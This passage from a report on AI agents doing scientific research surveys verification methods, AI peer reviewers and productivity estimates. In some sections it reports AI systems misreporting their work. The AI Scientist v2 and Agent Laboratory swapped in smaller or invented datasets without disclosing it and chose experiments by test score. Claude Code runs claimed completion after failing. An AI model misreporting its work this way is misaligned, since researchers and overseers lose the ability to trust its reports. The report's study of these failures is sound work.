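| Aggregation kinetics (how particles clump) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 22 |

The agents also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments on catalysts, which nobody has carried out. Most of the claimed results modestly extend published work, for example by replacing a general bound with an exact one in a special case. A few are more ambitious, including a disproof of a published conjecture. Gusev and Bernal Neira released all of the agents' work unedited.

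### How much of it anyone has checked

Gusev and Bernal Neira have checked only part of this output and found no major scientific error in it. They don't say how many drafts they checked, so the result is hard to interpret. Even if they had checked ten random drafts perfectly and found no major error, about a quarter of all the drafts could still contain one. In the controlled trials they cite, though, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript.

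Some results have better support because the agents wrote the proofs in Lean, a formal language, and a program checked every step. But Gusev and Bernal Neira haven't yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts' claims, so a valid proof could prove something slightly different from what the draft says.

They estimate that a full review would take months. At an assumed three working days for each potential paper and experimental programme, it comes to

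(45 + 8) × 3 = 159 working days

or more than seven months of one person's full-time work. They think this is more likely too low than too high. Schwartz spent about a week getting the results of a single paper right, after he had already corrected the first draft for several days. At a week each, the 45 papers alone would take most of a year.

The agents did find serious errors themselves. In one project, they built software that calculates limits on the best possible solution to an optimization problem and gives evidence for each limit. A separate program checks that evidence. The agents first reported checked limits for 269 of 289 standard test problems. In a later audit, other agents found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program and withdrew the claim. Only 188 of the old limits passed the repaired check, and a new run raised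 the number to 203. None of the rejected limits turned out to be false, but the evidence for them had been invalid.

Claude Opus 4.5 had done much worse at finding its own errors in Schwartz's project. The difference may be due to the newer models, to the use of fresh agents, sometimes from another company, to review work they hadn't written, or to both. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show how many errors the agents missed, since no person has independently reviewed the same material.

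Before these runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira had spent months building tools that let them direct the agents and approve each result before the work continued. Those tools never produced a body of meaningful results, while the unsupervised agents had results within a day. They conclude that their involvement had mostly held the agents back. That may be true of the amount of output, but better models also came out during this period, and nobody knows yet how many of the unsupervised results are correct, new and useful.

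They don't think people should try to review everything. A result can be trusted because it passed a mechanical check or because other agents or a person judged it sound, and they want each field to decide which of these it requires for each kind of result. A field could stop requiring human review for one kind of result once experts had tested samples and found that agents judged them no worse than people did. This seems reasonable, but most fields have no such tests.

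The experiment also carried a security risk because the agents had full access to the machine they ran on. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit they gave security too little thought, and they advise others to use a separate machine with no access to systems that anyone depends on.

### Systems that chain the stages together

The Purdue agents decided for themselves what to do next. Other developers have built the sequence of a research project into the software, so that the output of one stage becomes the input of the next. Three well-known systems do this in different ways:

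| | The AI Scientist | Kosmos | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sakana AI | Edison Scientific | FutureHouse |
| Starts from | An area of machine learning | A dataset and a broad question | The name of a disease |
| Stages | Ideas, experiments, paper, automated review | Repeated rounds of data analysis and literature search, then reports | Literature search, drug candidates, analysis of laboratory results, new candidates |
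| What people do | Choose the area | Supply the data and the question | Run the laboratory experiments |

A multi-stage study like this can fail at any stage. If each of four stages is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A later stage can catch an earlier mistake or build on it, as Claude did with the wrong central formula.

### The AI Scientist

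*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, drops those too close to existing papers, and then writes and runs the code for the experiments. The second version, v2, tries many variants of the code in each round and starts the next round from the best one. The system then writes the paper from its notes and plots, searches for citations over 20 rounds, and combines five AI reviews into a verdict on the paper.

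In 2025, the developers submitted three papers written by the AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were written by AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6.33 and would very probably have been accepted if the developers hadn't withdrawn it, as planned. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two out of three typical papers would have been accepted. The developers had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and they judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

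The automated reviewer is a weak last check because it would let a lot of weak work through. For papers from 2025, it matched the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers match each other, with the same balanced accuracy of 66%. Unlike human reviewers, it erred mainly by accepting too many papers. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an older experiment at another conference. The reviewer's scores also rose steadily as Lu and colleagues put newer models into The AI Scientist, which probably reflects real progress, though the measure is lenient.

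An independent test of the first version gave much worse results. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran it with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, on ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation software. Each paper it produced cost $6–15 and took about three and a half hours of human work. Coding errors stopped 5 of the 12 experiments, and one experiment meant to save energy instead improved accuracy and used more computing power. The system labelled well-known techniques as new, several papers contained invented numbers, and at least one still had the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". Anyone who read the papers could easily see these faults, unlike those that researchers found in v2.

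### Faults that only the code and logs reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested two open-source systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. They invented a task that no model could have seen in training: sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. They then secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%.

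The study's preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), lists 20 such runs of v2, with OpenAI's o3-mini writing the code. Three runs reported 100% accuracy and a fourth reported 97.5%. In these runs the system had used a smaller sample of the data or made up its own dataset, but it hadn't looked up the test answers. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change in data. Agent Laboratory also used a smaller sample or made up its own dataset in two of its 20 runs, apparently to save time, and didn't disclose this in either paper.

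Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method by its results on training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. The team gave each system five versions of an experiment and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that version in 49% of trials, up from 0% when the scores were in their original order. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

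Choosing a method by its test score makes it look better than it is. On 1,000 test examples, chance typically moves the score of a method with a true accuracy of 70% by up to about 1.4 percentage points. If a system tries five equally good methods and reports the best score, it will report about 71.7% on average, and with a hundred methods about 73.6%. The increase is smaller if the methods tend to get the same examples wrong. The paper would describe only one experiment, so it would mislead readers even if every statement in it were true.

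To test whether such faults could be detected, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit studies, half of which were faulty. They had planted some of the faults themselves. The model was right 53.7% of the time when it had only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A researcher who delegates a study should therefore keep the full record of what the agent ran, including the failed attempts. Many developers don't give outsiders such a record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 systems had released code, but only 38% had released the execution logs or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

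### Kosmos and the interpretation of results

Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours. In each round it starts up to ten analyses and literature searches, adds their results to a shared summary, and uses the summary to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites a paper or the code behind it, which makes the reports easier to check.

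In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who built the system, had scientists check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the supporting evidence. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of them. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last figure apparently represents 11 statements out of 19, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. Still, interpretations were the least reliable statements here, and they are usually what a reader takes away from a report.

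Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation biology. They asked whether the genes it had picked predicted an outcome any better than genes picked at random:

| Hypothesis from Kosmos | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation | 75.6% of random sets | False |
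| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts which other genes radiation switches on | 0.39% of random genes | Well supported |
| Twelve genes predict when prostate cancer returns | 1.7% or 37%, depending on the measure | Uncertain |

The second hypothesis also named another gene, OGT, which did no better than chance.

The verdicts "false" and "well supported" both seem too firm. The DNA repair hypothesis rested on only four cell lines. Four items can come in 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance 2 times in 24, or 8% of the time. Such data could neither establish nor refute the hypothesis, and anyone could have noticed this without rerunning the analysis. Of the 10,000 random genes, 39 did at least as well as CDO1. That is impressive if Kosmos chose CDO1 for biological reasons, but much less so if it searched thousands of genes for a good match. Nusrat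 and Nusrat couldn't settle this because they used the same data as Kosmos, but data from new cell lines could.

### Robin and the size of an effect

People do the laboratory work for Robin. The system used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris. It then suggested and ranked 30 existing drugs. The team tested five and returned the results to Robin, which analysed them and proposed more drugs. Ten further tests led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug.

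Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both support the conclusion that the drug has an effect, but they differ greatly on its size. The measurement depends on which cells the analyst counts, and human scientists also disagree about which to count. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but this wouldn't correct a choice that it makes every time. Robin's analysis agent also depended heavily on instructions written by experts.

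*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team has since confirmed some of its results in cells taken directly from human tissue. That is better evidence than a second analysis of the original data would be.

### What newer systems do

Most of these faults belong to models from 2024 and 2025, and later systems avoid many of them. *ScientistOne* (2026) introduces a system that links each claim to its evidence. Its developers compared the scores reported in AI-written papers with the scores they could verify, and found seven errors in papers by The AI Scientist v2 and none in their own system's papers. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes SAGE, which did better than v2 on code in a blind comparison on 12 topics, but both systems scored low for analysing their results, with no clear difference between them.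 Interpretation was also the weakest part in the findings on Kosmos.

Gusev and Bernal Neira report on a more capable system, Google's ScientistTwo. It improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine learning problems, at about $3,800 per problem, and human reviewers rated 33 of its papers as comparable to accepted papers written by people. Each problem had a program that scored results automatically. In another 2026 study they cite, an agent based on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, worked for six days on open research questions, and experts rejected both of its papers. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but automatic scoring probably helps a great deal.

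Newer models also do much better on the same test. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 tasks from real research, such as running simulations and fitting models to data. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%. Even the best model failed about a third of the tasks, and an agent's report may not show which ones. In a different test, which ran older models on 97 scientific workflows, three-quarters of the failed runs in Claude Code ended with a message that the work was complete.

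### How much supervision a study needs

A study needs less supervision when someone can recognise the right answer without trusting how the agent reached it. This is easy with a faster program that gives the same output, or with a computer-checked proof of a well-known conjecture once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the conjecture. Looking plausible isn't enough, since the plot Claude had altered in Schwartz's paper looks much like the final, correct one.

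When nobody can recognise the answer, it helps if the steps can be tested separately. Schwartz didn't know the final curve in advance, but he knew several conditions that any correct formula had to meet. The best time to apply such tests is before other work depends on the step. Let p be the chance that a step contains an error the test would catch, L the hours of work lost if the error comes to light only later, and C the hours the test takes. The test is worthwhile when

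p × L > C

If a central formula has a 10% chance of being wrong and discovering the error late would waste 40 hours, checking it first is worth up to four hours. By the same reasoning, nobody needs to watch an agent adjust the labels on a plot, because the expected loss is small. A researcher who can't name any test for an important step, and couldn't do the step without the agent, probably shouldn't delegate it without bringing in someone who can.

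The consequences of an error matter as much as its probability. An agent that picks five drugs for a cheap laboratory test can be wrong about four of them and still be useful, because the test will show which ones fail. A researcher can therefore let the agent work alone and spend the time on the experiments. If the same analysis were used to set a dose for patients, the difference between a 7.5-fold and a 1.75-fold effect could harm them, and a person would have to check each choice behind the analysis.

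## How to check the work, and what checking can miss

A researcher who does a calculation by hand checks much of it along the way. She knows why she dropped a term, which dataset she rejected and where she was unsure. A reader of the finished paper knows none of this and has to reconstruct it before judging whether the result is right. A researcher who delegates the calculation has to do the same, even if the paper is her own.

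Peer reviewers have always had this problem, but writing a paper used to take months, which limited how much there was to review, and AI removes that limit. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments, all written by late August, of the proofs. No confirmed error in a main result remained, but many of the assessments covered only parts of an argument.

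Questioning the author also helps less when the author is an agent. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) points out that an agent, unlike a person, has no reputation to lose if its explanation turns out to be unreliable. The explanation also may not match how the agent reached the result. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) list "verification asymmetry" as one of the main technical limits of delegated research. Programmers can sometimes accept all of a model's code without reading it, because a faulty prototype wastes only an afternoon, but a false scientific claim can mislead a whole field.

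However, some results are much easier to check than to produce. A computer may need months to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but it can multiply them in a fraction of a second. Mathematical proofs used to be much harder to check. According to Anthropic, Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took months to verify. In 2026, Claude agents wrote a version in the formal language Lean in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, compiled the 13 million lines himself, which he could do without reading them.

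Checking took little effort here because the agents had done the extra work of writing every step in a form that a program can test. Researchers can often make checking easier in the same way, by asking a model for test cases along with its code or for the exact passage behind each claim. This works less well when a result depends on judgment, such as which cells to count in a microscope image.

### Seven methods, from strongest to weakest

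| Method | Input | Procedure | Cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | A formal statement and a formal proof | A small program tests every step | Little to run, a lot to write | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Known cases | Code, and problems with known answers | Run the code and compare | Minutes to hours | Faults that appear only in new cases |
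| Physical experiment | A prediction that a measurement could contradict | Make the measurement | Often weeks or months | Misread instruments, or a right prediction for a wrong reason |
| Limits and consistency tests | A formula or a set of results | Check units, totals and simple special cases | Minutes, once someone has named the test | Any error that disappears in the cases tested |
| Independent rederivation | The question without the answer | Solve it again and compare | Up to as much as the original work | Assumptions that both solutions share |
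| Expert reading | The paper, preferably with code and logs | Read it and question each important step | Hours or days of scarce time | Slips in long calculations, and steps taken on trust |
| Review by a fresh model | The same material, in a new conversation | Ask for specific faults | Minutes, and from under a cent to about $50 a paper | Missing information, and blind spots shared with the first model |

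The table ranks methods by how strongly a pass supports the claim tested. The order roughly follows Ding and colleagues, who put formal verifiers at the top, then executable tests and physical measurements, with human judgment and model opinion near the bottom. The placement of the last two is debatable, because models now catch many errors that people overlook. A method low in the table may still be the only suitable one. For example, a computer-checked proof can't show that a drug works, and no program can establish that a correct theorem is worth having.

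A researcher can test an agent's work on cases where the answer is known, and can create such cases when none exist. If the agent has written code to measure an effect, she can run it on simulated data with an effect of known size and see whether the code recovers it. The tests should include awkward inputs, such as missing values. Mo cites a 2025 study which found that 35% of AI-written code was less robust than human code, and that over 90% of the weaknesses came from missing checks on conditions. Newer models probably do better, but a program that mishandles a missing value can still run without an error and return a wrong number.

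**Physical experiment.** Even a laboratory result depends on reading the measurement correctly. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory credited with making dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny raised questions about how the lab had identified what it made. Experiments are also too slow to test everything. AlphaFold has predicted 200 million protein structures, far more than anyone can measure. Mo recounts how researchers compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with 74 receptor structures. The predictions got the overall shape of the receptors right but often put the molecules that bind to them in the wrong place.

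**Limits and consistency tests.** Schwartz relied on these in his physics project. They are good at exposing wrong formulas but can't confirm a right one. For example, at low speeds, Einstein's formula for kinetic energy is close to

½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c²

If a model wrote ¾ instead of ⅜ in the second term, the formula would still have the right units and reduce to ½mv² at everyday speeds. The error would show only if someone tested the formula at higher speeds or derived that term.

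**Independent rederivation.** A second proof is valuable even if its author never read the first. One of OpenAI's ten results showed that a problem about finding nearby points in a lattice is hard to solve even approximately. The mathematician Song then proved a stronger result, which implies OpenAI's if the definitions and assumptions match. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this the best outside support for any of the ten.

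Another of the ten disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes. OpenAI claimed an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou independently found one pair, which confirms that the conjecture is false but does not test the claim of an infinite family.

An expert can find no error in a proof without having verified every step. Two specialists read OpenAI's proof of an inequality about volumes, and neither confirmed a mistake. One asked for minor revisions, while the other wanted major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, which is more informative than averaging the two verdicts.

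Experts can also raise false alarms. An early audit of another of the ten proofs reported an error in a formula about the probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the symbol's meaning from failure to success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the paper. Reviewers, human or AI, should therefore work from the original source file where possible.

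**Review by a fresh model.** The physicist Steve Hsu has one model write a derivation and separate instances, prompted to be sceptical, check it. *How useful is AI for research?* (Hsu, 2026) reports that a pipeline of this kind solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the same models typically solved one on their own. Hsu worries more about wrong conceptual leaps in persuasive prose than about calculation errors, and says some of those leaps sent him on "wild goose chases".

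### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it, after establishing four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
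2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Software can settle the last three points. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads to accept the entire proof. Another took 28 minutes on 80. The first point required people who understand both Lean and number theory. In ordinary notation, the formal statement is:

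for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

The statement would be false without the exception for negative even numbers, because the zeta function ζ is zero there. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the function has no value, because Lean requires a value for every input and the library assigns an artificial one.

Suppose someone had added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that ζ has no zeros there, so the altered statement would be true and easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

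Alpöge could not have made this mistake, because he used a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Most research has no ready-made statement, so whoever writes the proof, often a model, also writes the statement.

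People often make mistakes in formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains formal versions of theorems from 50 papers, written and reviewed by experts. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, or 22%. In seven more cases the formal version was faithful, but the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, has had 511 corrections for 3,604 statements, about one for every seven.

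Models miss such mistakes too. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of AI self-review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites of the proof, until a person found counterexamples. An agent's repeated failure to prove a statement is therefore a reason to check whether the statement is true.

Researchers have developed some practical ways to compare a formal statement with the intended one. *AIProver* (2026) has the model go through the original theorem clause by clause and find the part of the formal statement that expresses each object, assumption and conclusion. The model then checks for anything the formal version adds, such as an extra assumption. *EconCSLib* (2026) also has a model that hasn't been given the paper translate the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation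 with the original. Its developers found that errors at this stage were their most common problem.

The checking program can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof look checked. Alpöge's code uses a version of Lean that still had this bug, which is a good reason not to rely on compiling alone. The community also ran an exported copy of the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

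A certificate covers only the formal statement, and announcements can be broader. Alpöge also proved a generalised Riemann hypothesis, but Sutherland specifies that this covers only Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians sometimes use the name for a wider class. A certificate also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

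Formal proof is spreading quickly. In January, Computational Complexity's *AI and Research Papers* (2026) predicted that researchers in complexity theory would have to wait a while for it, because their theorems are hard even to state formally. By August, OpenAI's ten formalised results included some from complexity theory.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

Most papers have no formal proof, so researchers are turning to AI reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that added up to more than 100. Twelve AI systems reviewed the altered papers, along with clean copies to measure false alarms.

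Some systems received only a one-sentence request for a referee report. Others received detailed instructions of almost 6,000 words, or a 471-word version that named four kinds of error to look for. In the table, "false alarms" means the share of a system's criticisms of the clean copies that were clearly wrong.

| Reviewer and instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
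|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 68.9% | 76.1% | 17.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

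Skepthical is the researchers' own system. It combines models from three companies, must open the cited papers, and uses software to check mathematics and numbers. It cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, compared with around 50 cents and a minute or two for a single model.

Claude Code's work depended heavily on its instructions. In astrophysics, it wrote 21 substantial scripts to test the papers' claims when it had detailed instructions, but none when it had a one-sentence request and the same tools. Anyone who only asks an agent to "review this paper" may be getting less than half of what it can do.

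Citation errors in astrophysics were the hardest to find. Skepthical caught 47% of them, and no other system reached 30%. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. In machine learning, the best single models caught 58% of citation errors without opening any sources, apparently because their training covered that literature better. A researcher in a field with less coverage should therefore require the AI reviewer to open the cited sources.

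Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of mathematical criticisms were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. But the team judged the mathematical criticisms with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have made mistakes and could be biased towards Skepthical. Models did most of the other judging, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

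In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. Litvak made some of the errors by deleting text, such as a sentence on how the authors calculated their main measure.

Neither study gave its altered papers to human reviewers. In the trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors, which suggests that current models are better at this task. But those trials used different papers and different errors, and the comparison leaves out much of what experts do, such as recognising a badly chosen question.

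*To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on 60 published AI papers, and human researchers examined all 316 of its criticisms. They confirmed 263 (83%) but considered only 86 of these, about a quarter of the total, substantive. The checker found 60% of a separate set of planted errors, so the papers probably contained more mistakes than it reported, though real errors may be harder or easier to find than planted ones.

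Simple programs have an advantage in checking because their warnings need little interpretation. In *sciwrite-lint* (2026), basic text checks found 67 of 68 planted faults, such as citations that pointed nowhere, with no false alarms. The full tool also searched databases for each reference, often by title alone. A Claude model then judged 60% of the full tool's top findings false. It makes sense to run the basic checks first and save the expert's time for what those checks can't test.

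### Why extra reviewers help less than expected

Suppose that each of k reviewers catches a share d of the errors, independently of the others. The share that slips past all of them is

(1 − d)^k

If each reviewer independently catches 60% of the errors, one reviewer misses 40%, three together miss 6.4%, and ten together miss about 0.01%. Careful work would then need only a handful of mediocre reviewers.

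If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had made independent mistakes, the chance of any given error escaping them all would have been 0.015%, the product of their miss rates. He would have expected them to find all 100 errors between them. But seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, he had removed the authors' assurance that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system noted that it was missing.

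To include such a blind spot, let s be the share of errors that none of the reviewers can see. Each reviewer still catches a share d overall, so the share that slips through is

s + (1 − s) · (1 − d / (1 − s))^k

If each reviewer catches 60% of errors (d) but 7% of errors escape every reviewer (s), three reviewers together miss 11% of errors, compared with 6.4% if their misses were independent. Ten reviewers miss 7%, compared with 0.01%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 7%. The share of errors that every reviewer misses may also be larger for a new result than for these papers. In Schwartz's calculation, for example, three models all left in the same stray term.

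Adding reviewers still helps if they work differently from one another. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found nothing new, but pooling the results from all the systems raised the number of problems caught from 71 to 93. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no correlation between the numerical errors that Skepthical and Claude Code caught. In astrophysics, Skepthical missed 20% of the numerical errors and Claude Code missed 8.9%. If their misses were fully independent, the two together would miss about 1.8% (0.20 × 0.089).

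More reviewers also produce more comments to read. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, an average of 364 per paper. At two minutes each, one paper's comments would take about 12 hours to go through. Many were duplicates, and nobody has checked how many were right.

### What a clean sample shows

When an agent returns thousands of items, a researcher can check a random sample. Suppose that she checks n items and finds no error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, she can set this chance to 5%:

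(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent has copied 2,000 values out of published papers, and a researcher checks a random sample of 30 and finds no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is still about 10%. That would mean almost 200 wrong values. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would have to check 300 and find no errors.

The formula holds only if she notices every error in the items she checks. If she catches only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d). With 30 items and a 60% chance of spotting each error, the limit is about 17%. A tired checker who skims 100 items may therefore learn less than a careful one who checks 50.

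Sampling works for a table of separate values, where each error does limited damage, but it fails when one claim supports the rest. In a paper with 100 claims, 99 of which follow from a single formula, a random sample of 30 leaves out the formula 70% of the time. If the formula is wrong but the other claims follow correctly from it, a checker who tests whether each step follows from the previous one would find no errors. The measured error rate would be zero and the true one could be as low as 1%, yet the paper would be useless.

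### Checking tools built into research software

Some research software now does part of this checking automatically. Anthropic announced Claude Science, a set of research agents and tools, on 30 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, a background reviewer flags wrong citations, numbers it can't trace to a source, and figures that don't match the code behind them. The software also stores the code, computing environment and conversation that produced each figure.

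Early users found these features helpful but insufficient. Mackenzie spoke to three scientists for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said that early testers had asked for a "replication" button, which makes the AI review its own output sceptically. He saw a noticeable improvement in accuracy. Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute used Claude Science for literature reviews and liked being able to see where each fact came from. But the tool made occasional mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully, and it wasn't good enough at judging the quality of the papers it cited.

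These are impressions from a few users, two of whom had early access from Anthropic, and neither they nor the company gave error rates. Tracing a number to its code saves the checker from reconstructing where the number came from, but it doesn't show that the code uses the right formula. When Claude reviews work by Claude, it will probably miss some of the same errors, so researchers should add a different kind of check for important claims.

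### A procedure for delegated work

1. **Set the acceptance tests before delegating.** Write down what the result has to satisfy, such as known cases, limits and totals, and what would lead to its rejection. It is easy to settle for tests that a polished result happens to pass. Keep at least one known answer from the agent, and don't let it edit the tests.
2. **Keep logs automatically.** Mo recommends that the software record prompts, outputs, model versions and settings as the work proceeds, because nobody can reconstruct thousands of an agent's decisions afterwards. The logs should include failed runs.
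3. **Run the mechanical checks.** Compile the code, test the units and totals, and look up the references. Return the failures to the agent before a person spends time on the rest.
4. **Check the claims that carry the most.** List the claims without which the conclusion would collapse, and test each one with the strongest method in the table that applies. For a formal proof, this includes comparing the statement with the intended theorem. Check only a random sample of the claims that don't support others.
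5. **Stop when checking costs more than redoing.** Compare the hours of checking that remain with the hours it would take to redo the work and check that. Ignore the hours already spent.

Suppose a researcher has spent six hours checking an agent's analysis, and redoing it by hand would take ten hours, including checks. If she expects to need another four hours to finish checking, she should continue. If she expects to need another 15, starting again is faster, and she can then check the agent's result against her own independent one. If she can neither finish the check nor redo the work, she should leave the claim out or state plainly that nobody has verified it.

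## How much faster research gets

A productivity multiplier depends on how long the work would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe that for a project done with AI, so it has to be estimated, and the choice of comparison can change the multiplier severalfold.

### One physics paper, several multipliers

Matthew Schwartz's physics paper with Claude took two weeks. He estimates that without AI he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student.

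| Without AI | Time needed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz alone | 13–22 weeks | 6.5–11 |
| Schwartz with a student | 52–104 weeks | 26–52 |

His own figure of a tenfold speedup fits the comparison with working alone. He also writes that the project took two weeks "instead of the usual year", which would make it 26 times faster. The larger figure applies if he would otherwise have given the problem to a student, but the year's work would also have helped train the student as a physicist.

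These multipliers are based on calendar weeks rather than hours of work, and professors rarely spend whole weeks on one calculation. Suppose Schwartz would have spent 15 hours a week on the calculation for 17 weeks without Claude, or 255 hours, and that he spent 50 hours a week on it for two weeks with Claude, or 100 hours. The multiplier would then be 8.5 in calendar time but only about 2.6 in working hours.

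Schwartz had also picked a problem that suited the model, and a multiplier from one successful project leaves out the projects that failed. He now does all his research with language models, usually on four or five projects at once, and says that most of the ambitious problems he tries don't work out. To include the failures, divide the time per attempt by the success rate:

time per success = time per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

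If an attempt takes two weeks and one in four succeeds, each success takes eight weeks on average. The same work takes 13–22 weeks without AI, so AI makes it only 1.6–2.7 times faster. This understates the speedup, because projects without AI also fail and the 13–22 weeks doesn't include time spent on those failures.

People have asked Schwartz why he isn't writing a paper every two weeks. He replies that he doesn't see why he should, and he is using the time to learn and try harder problems. Counting his papers would therefore miss much of whatever he has gained.

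### Counting all the hours

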